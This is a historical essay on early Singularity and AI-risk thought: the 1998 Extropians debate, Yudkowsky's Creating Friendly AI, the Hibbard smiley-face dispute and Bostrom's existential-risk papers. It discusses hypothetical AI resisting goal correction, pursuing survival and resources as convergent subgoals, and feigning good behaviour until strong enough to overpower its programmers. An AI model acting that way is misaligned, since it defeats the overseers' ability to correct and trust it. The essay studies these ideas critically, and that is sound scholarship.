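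Yudkowsky had offered a more explicit model in an essay called *Staring Into the Singularity*, and Hanson called it the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Suppose that computer speeds double every two years, and that computers as able as people then take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

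2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so on paper the speed becomes infinite.

Hanson objected that more brainpower had not shortened the doubling time before. Humanity had tripled in number since 1930 without any matching effect on computers. If the number of hardware researchers doubled next year, he doubted anyone would expect the doubling time to halve. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why growth from this loop should turn from exponential into explosive.

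Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback, and that his scenario "does not describe a plausible situation". It left out nanotechnology and, more importantly, any improvement in the quality of thought. He thought that, with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could produce a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. This expressed his confidence but didn't replace the model he had withdrawn. A savings account also has positive feedback, so the argument depends on how strong the feedback is.

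Vinge joined in on 16 September with a division into three cases: no recognisable Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He thought that the AI route had a high chance of a hard takeoff. He also ranked the scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff, spread over a great many small networked processors.
2. No Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
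3. Two scenarios tied: intelligence amplification, and "Metaman", in which people and machines gradually merge into a global organism.

Vinge put the possibility of no Singularity in second place. In his replies to the commentators, he imagined a law that would prevent one, under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware's. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same amount, so exponential progress in chips would give only linear progress in what they could do. He didn't claim the law was true. He suggested watching whether engineers of very large systems turned to less predictable, more biological methods, which he would take as a sign that the Singularity was coming.

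Vinge also wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He feared a hard takeoff during an arms race in which two countries each believed that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good. As they spied on each other, the race would come down to its final hours, and both sides would take very big chances. He thought that "might be a real extinction event". He had argued in 1993 that competition made the Singularity impossible to stop, and here he added that it might make the people building a superintelligence reckless.

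Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity*, described a scenario that didn't depend on anyone solving the software problem. He argued that nanotechnology would let people copy human brains into computers that ran them about a million times faster. The copies, called uploads, would live through more than two thousand years in a day and could use the time to design better computers for themselves. Hanson had set this scenario aside because he thought Vinge disavowed it, but Vinge said he hadn't. Vinge liked that uploading avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. But he thought it gives only "weak superhumanity", a human mind that runs faster. In 1993 he had asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

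On 16 September, Hanson gave up. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. That is a little harsh, because Vinge had at least offered the analogy with evolution. But Vinge didn't answer either objection about growth in his posts to the list on 16 and 19 September.

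Yudkowsky didn't think Vinge needed to defend the idea alone. In a reply to Hanson on 11 September, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that reading Vinge's idea had "transformed my life", but that it was too abstract to debate until someone turned it into a specific model. Later that day he wrote that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, and presented positive feedback as a principle he was adding to Vinge's. So by his own account he got the basic idea from Vinge. The addition was less new than he made it sound, since Vinge's essay quotes Good's paragraph describing that same feedback.

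The September posts dealt mainly with whether a Singularity would come, how fast, and whether we could understand it. That December, list members discussed what values to give a superintelligence. Bostrom wanted to build in a moral system, and Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out whatever moral system people have, and how they meant it to apply, even if they had never defined it.

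### Yudkowsky's three schools

During the September debate, Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible in which each participant saw the Singularity through his own profession. Vinge the mathematician saw models breaking down, and Hanson the economist saw a fast but knowable revolution like earlier ones. Nine years later, Yudkowsky sorted the views by their arguments in a short essay, which MIRI (2007), then called the Singularity Institute, published on its blog on 30 September. He distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

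| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Only a mind at least as smart could predict it, so for us it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
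| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter | Each improvement triggers on average more than one other of similar size, up to superintelligence | Good and Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky held that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending the present trend in computer chips to 2099 contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim because it makes a prediction at all, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim because it assumes that progress will keep its old pace once smarter minds are driving it.

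The strong Intelligence Explosion claim states explicitly what Good had assumed, that each improvement would trigger more than one other. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, as Turing had, but the essay on MIRI's blog gives no evidence that the condition would hold.

Yudkowsky was relaying older ideas here and credited his sources, but he got some of the history wrong. He said that the Event Horizon was the original meaning of "Singularity" and that Vinge coined the word. Vinge himself had quoted an earlier use by von Neumann, about accelerating progress, which fits the Accelerating Change school at least as well as the Event Horizon. Yudkowsky also put Vinge in a single school, although Vinge's 1993 essay combines a forecast from hardware trends, the claim that prediction fails past the Singularity, and Good's idea of a runaway intelligence explosion.

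Sorting the meanings wasn't new either. In his comment for the 1998 discussion, the writer Damien Broderick included three varieties of singularity from Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen, and Vinge discussed them in his reply. One was a "prediction horizon", which is close to Yudkowsky's Event Horizon. Yudkowsky had taken part in the same discussion but didn't mention Sandberg's list. He may have forgotten it or never noticed it. His clearest addition was to split each claim into a modest version and a strong one, so one can accept Good's feedback loop without accepting that it runs away.

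LessWrong's wiki later repeated the three schools and credited them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, so its readers could trace each idea to someone outside the blogs. Other writers continued to merge the schools. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" for the same thing, applying Vinge's word to Good's argument.

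## Creating Friendly AI (2001) and the SL4 list

In the 1998 debate on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky was mostly concerned with how fast a machine could improve itself. In September 2000 he turned to how to make such a machine benevolent, and planned a small paper on this as part of a longer work on AI. He announced a draft to the list on 18 April 2001 in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), reporting that the small paper was now more than twice as long as the rest of the work put together. The Singularity Institute published version 1.0 on 15 June. The length put some people off. A year later a correspondent, Eugen Leitl, complained that Yudkowsky kept sending people to "an unreadable >800 kBytes document" (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2002, *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*).

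### A design for a benevolent machine

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit humans and don't harm them. The definition covers any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including one far beyond human ability. He therefore ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because they would fail as it improved. He also advised designers to assume they couldn't restrain it by force.

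Yudkowsky wanted designers to be conservative the way engineers are. A cautious person forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but an engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. For AI, the engineer's assumption is a hard takeoff that takes weeks or hours, ends with a machine that has its own advanced nanotechnology, and gives the programmers no chance to correct a fatal mistake. He also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

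Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems: Friendship content (which decisions are right), acquisition (how an AI learns that content) and structure (how to build an AI that wants to learn it). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. For content he used a working assumption, "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI tries to fulfil people's requests and avoids causing pain, death or alteration that they haven't agreed to. He expected the programmers to get some of the ethics wrong, and he wanted a structure that would let the AI find and fix their errors.

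Yudkowsky wanted to give an AI the hidden mental machinery people use when they argue about ethics, rather than a written list of human values. He called the conclusions people argue about the icing on the cake, and thought the machinery was far harder to duplicate. This is close to the later claim that human values are too complicated to specify, but in 2001 he found it encouraging, because he thought that if the machinery could be transferred, the AI could work out the values for itself.

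*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the Singularity Institute's short introduction, illustrates the purpose of the structure with a car factory's AI whose absolute supergoal is to paint cars green. If the management then decides on red, the AI will resist the change because it can predict that with a new goal it would paint fewer cars green. An AI that treats its goal as a guess about what people want, which they may correct, has a reason to accept the change. The institute thought this kind of goal system would take little effort compared with building AI.

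### Where a subgoal gets its value

In Yudkowsky's model, only supergoals have value of their own. A subgoal has value because the system predicts that it will lead to another goal, and it loses that value if the prediction changes. Getting into the car matters because it leads to driving to work, and driving to work matters because it leads to a salary.

He gave a numerical example. If doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, then A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event E that has an 83% chance of leading to A is worth

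0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29

If A becomes less desirable, so does E, and if E stops leading to A, the system has no reason to bring E about. With unlimited computing power, a system could do without subgoals and choose each action by predicting how well it would serve the supergoals.

Yudkowsky thought most fears about AI came from assuming that machines would resemble people. He asked what an AI would do if someone punched it in the nose. A human gets angry and wants to hit back, because that reaction evolved long before anyone could reason about deterrence. A young AI would register that a fist had hit its nose, and might decide to stand somewhere else next time. It would hit back only if it worked out that retaliating changes how others behave, and only when this served its supergoals.

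People kept telling Yudkowsky that an AI would turn a habit as useful as retaliation into an instinct, because instincts are faster. He answered that on a fast computer the instinct would save only about a millisecond, but would make the AI retaliate even when this damaged its current goals, so the change would do those goals more harm than good.

He extended the argument to selfishness. Human goals centre on the self because natural selection works mainly on individuals. A machine that did not evolve would not put itself at the centre unless someone added that feature. He called this difference the foundation stone of Friendly AI because it meant that programmers wouldn't have to suppress a selfish nature.

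But a machine without selfishness can still be dangerous. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose only supergoal is to keep city traffic moving. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds, because it had never occurred to this "ordinary, everyday traffic controller" that doing so was bad. Good had told people to watch the motivation of their machines without explaining how a capable one could come to have the wrong aims. In Yudkowsky's example, this happens without malice or human ambition because the machine's goal leaves something out.

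### Convergent subgoals

In Section 5.2.7.1, "Convergent Subgoals", which is only about two pages long, Yudkowsky pointed out that some subgoals arise from many different supergoals, even if no designer puts them in. The most obvious is becoming more effective, since a more capable system can usually achieve more, whatever its supergoal.

He derived both this and survival from a more general principle. A typical goal system favours a future that contains an effective entity with the same goals, and any such entity will do, even one that has just arrived from the star Aldebaran. Self-improvement is a simple way to make sure the entity is effective, and survival is a simple way to make sure it has the right goals. A machine could therefore protect itself without fearing death. By the same reasoning, it should be willing to give way to a more capable successor that shared its goals.

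Turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, or "computronium", is also a convergent subgoal. It follows from any supergoal that a system could fulfil more completely with massive computing power or physical capability. Yudkowsky granted that the extra benefit of converting everything might be extremely small, but even a small benefit is enough reason to do it unless the system's goals give some weight to the current arrangement of matter, including people and the Earth.

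He listed the convergent subgoals that designers could welcome in a Friendly AI: self-enhancement, curiosity and something that does the job of a human aesthetic sense. He also listed two to avoid: converting human bodies into computronium, and preserving the current supergoals, which would stop the AI from accepting corrections, as in the green cars example.

He gave two kinds of exception to the argument. First, survival helps only with goals that need continued attention, or that a system can fulfil better by giving them attention. A system whose goal can't be undone once fulfilled has no further use for its own existence after fulfilling it. He wasn't sure what such a machine would do next. It might become inactive, pursue some leftover subgoal, or act at random, in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". Second, a subgoal doesn't arise if it contradicts the supergoal, so a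 machine whose supergoal is to end its own existence won't try to survive.

The exception for finished goals is narrow, because a machine can rarely be certain that it has finished. If it sees even a tiny chance of an error in its work, it has a reason to keep existing so that it can keep checking.

After setting out these limits, Yudkowsky concluded that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". In his model, converting the solar system is valuable to a machine only as a means, so if its supergoals include the welfare of the people who live there, the plan defeats its own purpose. This conclusion holds only if the supergoals are right. Yudkowsky gave the same convergence as the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence is Friendly, because an AI with almost any other goals would have a use for our atoms.

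*Creating Friendly AI* argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive and gather resources, seven years before Omohundro published his own derivation. The April draft's table of contents already lists a section called "Convergent subgoals", so the argument probably predates the official publication. The claim did not originate on the rationalist blogs, though one of their two main writers may have originated it.

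### The confidence fades

*Creating Friendly AI* is hopeful, but Yudkowsky had been even more hopeful in an earlier post to the Extropians list, *Why would AI want to be friendly?* In that post, he described designing an AI that, because it is a friend, "can be trusted to recover from any mistakes made by the programmers".

Yudkowsky later dated a change of mind to the year after the book. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an autobiographical post published on Overcoming Bias on 30 September 2008, he described looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. He also recalled persuading another would-be AI builder that finding the right measure of success for an evolutionary algorithm wouldn't make the result safe. The man cried out that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky regarded that reaction as a trap and wrote that he had known better than to fall into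 it over his own proposals.

The designs are four years older than *Creating Friendly AI*, so the post is not a direct verdict on the book, and it is a recollection from six years later. But his messages from the intervening years support the date. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message of 10 May, Yudkowsky (2003) called the book "confessedly incomplete" and wrote that coming up with a model of Friendly AI that works "is very hard". He added that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch. Two years earlier, the institute had expected this task to add only a little to the work of building AI.

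By June 2006 he had given up nearly all of the book's solutions. *Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes a message in which he said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a passage rederiving a standard result. He thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held, and observed that it is "far easier to say what is wrong than what is right".

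Yudkowsky had called convergent subgoals manageable because a Friendly AI's supergoals would keep them in check. Without a workable way to give a machine those supergoals, he was left with only the warning that machines would develop such subgoals. The pessimism of his blog posts therefore required no new argument about what machines would do.

### The machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis

Two examples recur in the texts of these years. In one, which Yudkowsky called the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that nobody had proved when he wrote. To get enough computing power for the proof, the AI converts the whole solar system, Earth included, into computronium, and everyone dies.

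He saw two ways for this to happen. In the first, a Friendly AI might be working on the proof because somebody asked for it, and fail to notice that its plan would kill that person. He thought this unlikely, because an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to see the problem. Even a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan affects would make it examine the consequences more carefully. He also expected such a fault to cause many harmless mistakes in the laboratory before it caused a fatal one.

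The other way is to make the proof the AI's supergoal, perhaps its only one. Extra intelligence doesn't help here, because the AI has made no mistake by its own standards. The programmers want the proof for a reason, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people, but they have given the AI the goal without the reason. Yudkowsky thought that doing this outright would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but that milder versions were among the most common proposals from people worried about controlling AI. They wanted to fix some rule permanently in the AI as a supergoal, although they valued the rule only as a means.

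He named no source for the example, but he didn't present it as his own. He introduced it once as something a sceptic might raise and once as a variant of one of the failures people asked about most often. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, credit it to Marvin Minsky, citing the 2010 edition of a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In their summary of Minsky's version, the machine consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that can search through proofs more efficiently.

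Both versions use the same theorem, which is an odd enough choice to suggest that they are linked. Minsky is a plausible originator, since he had warned about self-improving programs in the early 1980s, and Yudkowsky's remarks imply that the example was already circulating. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also had no reason to favour Minsky, as both were affiliated with the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. However, the textbook edition they cite appeared nine years after Yudkowsky's book, which is the earliest dated text in this chain, so the case for Minsky depends on later reports by others.

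Bostrom used a version of this example in his 2002 paper on existential risks. His superintelligence, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. He didn't name the Riemann hypothesis, but he explained the disaster as the result of mistakenly promoting a subgoal to a supergoal. The solar system, the questioner's death and the explanation all match Yudkowsky's version, whereas Minsky's machine, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe it, consumes only the Earth. Bostrom therefore probably got the example from Yudkowsky, either from the book or from conversation on the lists. It had been circulating for at least five years by the time the blogs opened.

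### Hibbard's smiling humans

The other example came out of an argument between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, on Yudkowsky's list SL4. The name is short for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling ideas about future technology are. In a 2001 journal article, Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

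Hibbard (2003) attacked the Singularity Institute's (SIAI's) approach in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, dated 9 May 2003. He objected that the institute's recommendations relied on words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them, so whoever built the AI could define them to suit themselves. He expected corporations to build machines that valued profit and governments to build machines that valued political and military power, and he wanted democratic regulation to prevent both.

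Yudkowsky replied the next day. He accepted that the definitions were missing but rejected the politics. He argued that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that a company that tried to build an AI devoted to its own profit would lose control of it like anyone else. He worried that someone would get the definitions wrong by accident. Hibbard's regulations might suit machines that improved gradually, but Yudkowsky was concerned with "AIs that go FOOM, as in a hard takeoff". "Foom" later became the popular name for his 2008 debate with Hanson on Overcoming Bias, so the blog didn't originate that term either. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also took part, thought the disagreement was largely about how quickly the Singularity would develop.

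On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe a single regulation in enough detail to enforce (quoted in Hibbard 2003, a reply in the same thread). Hibbard drafted one, and on 29 May Yudkowsky objected to the idea of rewarding an AI for happiness in human expressions "as trained by human behavior experts". Yudkowsky pointed out, in a passage Hibbard (2003) quoted the next day, that a euphoria drug would satisfy this goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

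Hibbard answered that this described a crude reflex without intelligence. He argued that a truly intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which human happiness goes with family life, friends, freedom and a meaningful job. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was one of his own basic values, but it never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

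Hibbard's example of his wife is touching but doesn't help him much. He cares about her as well as the sound of her voice, so a recording would deprive him of something he values, whereas the machine in his proposal has only the signal. His better reply was that Yudkowsky's argument counts against any values defined by things a machine can observe. Yudkowsky would have agreed, but he regarded that as the problem, while Hibbard regarded it as a sign that the argument proved too much.

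In 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley-faces in the draft of his chapter on AI for the book that Bostrom was co-editing. He asked whether a superintelligence built to Hibbard's plan would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard objected that such a machine would recognise expressions better than any human and would never be fooled by a picture. In *Reply to AIRisk*, his formal response to the chapter, he accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which rewards shape behaviour, with one simple type of neural network. He also thought that Yudkowsky cared more about dramatic effect than about the truth.

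The two debated the scenario on SL4 that June, in messages collected by Hibbard. Hibbard found it inconsistent, since it required a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell them apart but denied that it would therefore classify them as we do. He argued that classification depends on something besides the picture, because a picture doesn't contain a label marking it as a good or bad example. If the machine learned from photographs of smiling people, those photographs would fit both a category that included molecular smiley-faces and one that excluded them.

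Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what counts as a human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories. This is a reasonable answer, but it defends a different design from the one he proposed in 2001. He had then wanted to hard-wire the recogniser, so any errors in it would have remained as the machine became more intelligent. By 2004 he had replaced hard-wiring with continued learning, in which human agreement would shape the machine's definition of happiness, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticise the newer version. Yudkowsky offered only a footnote. He also thought the new design moved the problem without solving it, because a machine rewarded for agreement could fill the world with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!".

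Two years later, on 24 August 2008, Yudkowsky brought the argument to Overcoming Bias. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky 2008) quotes Hibbard's proposal and his protest, then largely repeats the case Yudkowsky had made on SL4. It reuses the example of a machine trained on labelled smiles that encounters molecular smiley-faces for the first time, but replaces most of the dogs in the original with frowns.

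The post also contains a calculation that is not in the June 2006 message. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every possible image into those that count and those that don't, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. No realistic set of training pictures can narrow these down to one. The concept the machine learns therefore depends on how it is built to generalise, which may not match how we do.

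The calculation shows that examples alone can't determine a concept, but it doesn't follow that a machine will learn a bizarre one. Children also learn from limited examples, and they mostly end up with the same concepts as their parents. Yudkowsky's argument depends on machines generalising differently from children, and the number of possible concepts can't show that they do.

He also argued that a perfect concept of a smile wouldn't be enough. A machine that recognised exactly the expressions Hibbard had in mind could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This is a stronger objection to the 2001 proposal than the smiley-face example, because it holds even if everything Hibbard claimed about recognition is true. The May 2003 message already contained the core of this objection, in its example of a drug that produced real smiles on real people.

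The 2003 message explains more clearly than the 2008 post why an AI might behave well while it is weak. In the post, the young AI behaves well because pleasing its programmers is the only way it can get smiles. A commenter objected that those few smiles would be trivial next to what it could make later, so its main reason for behaving well would be to trick the programmers until it was strong enough. Yudkowsky had already allowed for this on SL4, where the machine waits as long as it expects to lose a fight. Readers who met the argument only on the blog got a weaker version of it unless they also read the comments.

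### Minds in general

The dispute with Hibbard kept returning to how much an artificial mind would have in common with a human one. Yudkowsky gave his best-known answer on Overcoming Bias on 25 June 2008, two months before the post about smiles, when he described the design space of minds-in-general. He argued that humans occupy a tiny dot in that space, because a species that reproduces sexually has to share nearly all of its brain design. Artificial intelligences could lie almost anywhere else, so the word "AI" conveys very little about a mind. He wrote that it is a mistake to ask what "AIs" will do, as if they formed a natural class.

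Most of this comes from "Beyond Anthropomorphism", a chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky wrote that its aim was to find features of thought that belong to humans "rather than minds in general". Both texts also explain the error the same way. People predict what another mind will do by imagining themselves in its place, which works only if the other mind is built like theirs. The phrase "minds in general" also stayed in use. It appears in a heading in *What is Friendly AI?* and, as "minds-in-general", in the abstract of a paper that Yudkowsky (2002) wrote for a planned book on AI.

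He was also not the first to think of minds as points in a space. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984, as Yampolskiy (2014) points out in *The Universe of Minds*.

The 2008 post makes a numerical argument that the chapter lacks. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible designs. Any one of them could disprove a claim that all minds do something, or that none do, so Yudkowsky concluded that we should avoid both kinds of claim. This is good advice, but we can learn little from it about the machines people will actually build, because programmers don't choose designs at random from the whole space.

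He also used the idea for a different purpose in 2008. In the book, the strangeness of artificial minds was mostly good news, because an AI would have no instinct for revenge or hunger for power, and its programmers would be free to give it a better nature. In the post, he dropped this optimism and rejected the assumption that a machine will be either hostile or decent in human ways.

Taken strictly, the advice also rules out saying that every intelligent machine will try to survive and gather resources. Yudkowsky had avoided that mistake seven years earlier in the section on convergent subgoals, where he made the claim only for "generic" goals and described machines for which it would be false.

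## Bostrom's early papers on superintelligence and extinction

While Yudkowsky was writing about AI for mailing lists and his own institute, Bostrom was presenting closely related ideas to academics. In 1998 he was a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and he later moved to Oxford. Between 1997 and 2005 he wrote five papers on superintelligence and human extinction that other scholars could cite. He finished all of them before the blog Overcoming Bias opened.

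### The forecast of 1998

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at almost everything, including science and social skills. This definition is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they aren't single intellects, and pointed out that nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community.

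Much of the paper is about when computers will be powerful enough to match a brain. Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron, the signals per second and the bits per signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 ≈ 10^17 operations per second

Bostrom treated his higher estimate as an upper limit, because many neurons seem to duplicate one another's work. His lower estimate, 10^14 operations per second, came from Moravec, who had worked out how much computing a robot needs to do the retina's job and scaled that up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

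For the software, Bostrom expected researchers to copy the way the brain learns. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand this well enough in about fifteen years. For progress after that, he relied on Good's feedback loop and added that one AI could copy another's skills directly instead of being trained.

In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure on schedule, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This was consistent with his forecast, which allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. In 2008 he added that he had only outlined the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he thought was less than 50% likely.

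The paper contains very little about danger. Bostrom wrote that whether programmers could guarantee that a superintelligence would be harmless was "a contentious topic", and he thought people would probably build one even without a guarantee. He thanked Finney, Hanson and McCluskey for their suggestions, but did not thank Yudkowsky by name. Bostrom and these four are the people named in the 2006 notice about Overcoming Bias.

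In 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people needed to do anything to make a superintelligence turn out well. On the Extropians list on 22 November, Bostrom described Yudkowsky as thinking that the world after the Singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom answered that several outcomes might be possible, and that human choices made beforehand might decide between them. Six years later Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Bostrom didn't originate the point, since Good had already said in 1959 that the outcome depends on the aims we give machines, but he was defending it in 1998 against Yudkowsky, who later became its best-known advocate.

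### Existential risk

The philosopher John Leslie published a book on human extinction, *The End of the World*, in 1996. Bostrom called it excellent, and Leslie commented on the paper in which Bostrom named a category wider than extinction, existential risks. Bostrom presented an early version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. In the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he invited comments on a written version about "what I call 'existential risks'".

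Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classified risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Under this scheme, a car theft is personal and recoverable, while a genocide is local and unrecoverable. An existential risk affects everyone and makes recovery impossible. Bostrom formally defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

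The second half of the definition takes the category beyond extinction. In three of Bostrom's four classes, somebody survives, at least for a long time:

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act | Nuclear war |
| Crunch | Humans live on but never become posthuman | A world government that stops technological progress |
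| Shriek | Some posthuman world arises, but only a narrow and mostly undesirable version | One uploaded mind takes over and shuts everyone else out |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Competition eliminates every activity that isn't productive |

Bostrom used "posthuman" to mean beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. His definition of existential disaster therefore includes a transhumanist judgement, because it would cover a future in which humanity stayed as it is for a million happy years and never became posthuman. People who reject this judgement can still worry about "bangs", his term for sudden disasters that cause extinction, and that worry is enough for the AI risk argument.

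Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of probability, and "Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth, below deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. The one-paragraph entry contains the example of the machine that converts the solar system into a calculator, and in it Bostrom cites a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis. That citation strengthens the case that he got the example from Yudkowsky. A flawed superintelligence appears again among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out its faulty goals.

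Bostrom had several reasons for studying such different dangers together. People usually learn to manage a risk by trial and error, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Neither evolution nor culture has prepared us for events that have never happened. Protection also benefits every country and all future generations, so each country has an incentive to leave it to others.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and didn't calculate it from the separate risks. He thought the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were 1%, because so much was at stake. He also proposed a rule of thumb for moral action called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

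The paper also linked extinction to bias, which later became the official theme of Overcoming Bias. Bostrom suspected that people judge what is realistic partly by the films and novels they know. Few films end with humanity suddenly dying out, because that isn't much fun to watch, so we may find such an ending less believable than a war that human heroes win. He called this "good-story bias". Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter on bias discussed the same theme at length.

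### The cost of delay

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the standard philosophical explanation of why extinction would be so much worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone, which is that it would also prevent all the generations who could have lived afterwards. Bostrom's 2002 paper doesn't cite Parfit, and neither does the paper in which he estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent.

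Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with a cost of going slowly. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He estimated how many lives each century of delay in colonising the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would cost:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, the energy of one star could power about 10^42 computer operations per second, which makes 10^55 for all of them.
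3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second, so the supercluster could support 10^55 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 lives.
5. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is roughly 10^29 lives per second.

(The last division gives about 3 × 10^28, which Bostrom rounded up.)

Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a human life can use his second estimate. If each star could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion (10^13) fewer lives.

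Ćirković, later Bostrom's co-editor, had already estimated the loss in a 2002 paper, at 10^46 lives or more per century. Bostrom cited the paper but thought its estimate assumed too much about future technology, so he replaced it with a lower one. His main contribution was the conclusion he drew from the numbers.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though delay means that a vast number of potential lives are never lived. Delay loses only the lives that would have been lived during the delay, while an existential disaster loses all future lives. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

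Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. Suppose the colonised supercluster would support a constant population for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that future, which is as much as we would gain by cutting the risk of never getting there by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the acceptable delay is even longer. The number of lives per second is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the 10^29 doesn't affect the choice between safety and speed, although it does make both look far more important than other causes.

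The result depends on valuing future lives as much as present ones. Bostrom thought his conclusion would hold even with some discounting of the future, but an ordinary constant rate would overturn it. At 1% a year, postponing everything by one year loses about 1% of its value, so a percentage point of safety would justify a delay of only a year or two, instead of 10 million years. Bostrom noted that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting.

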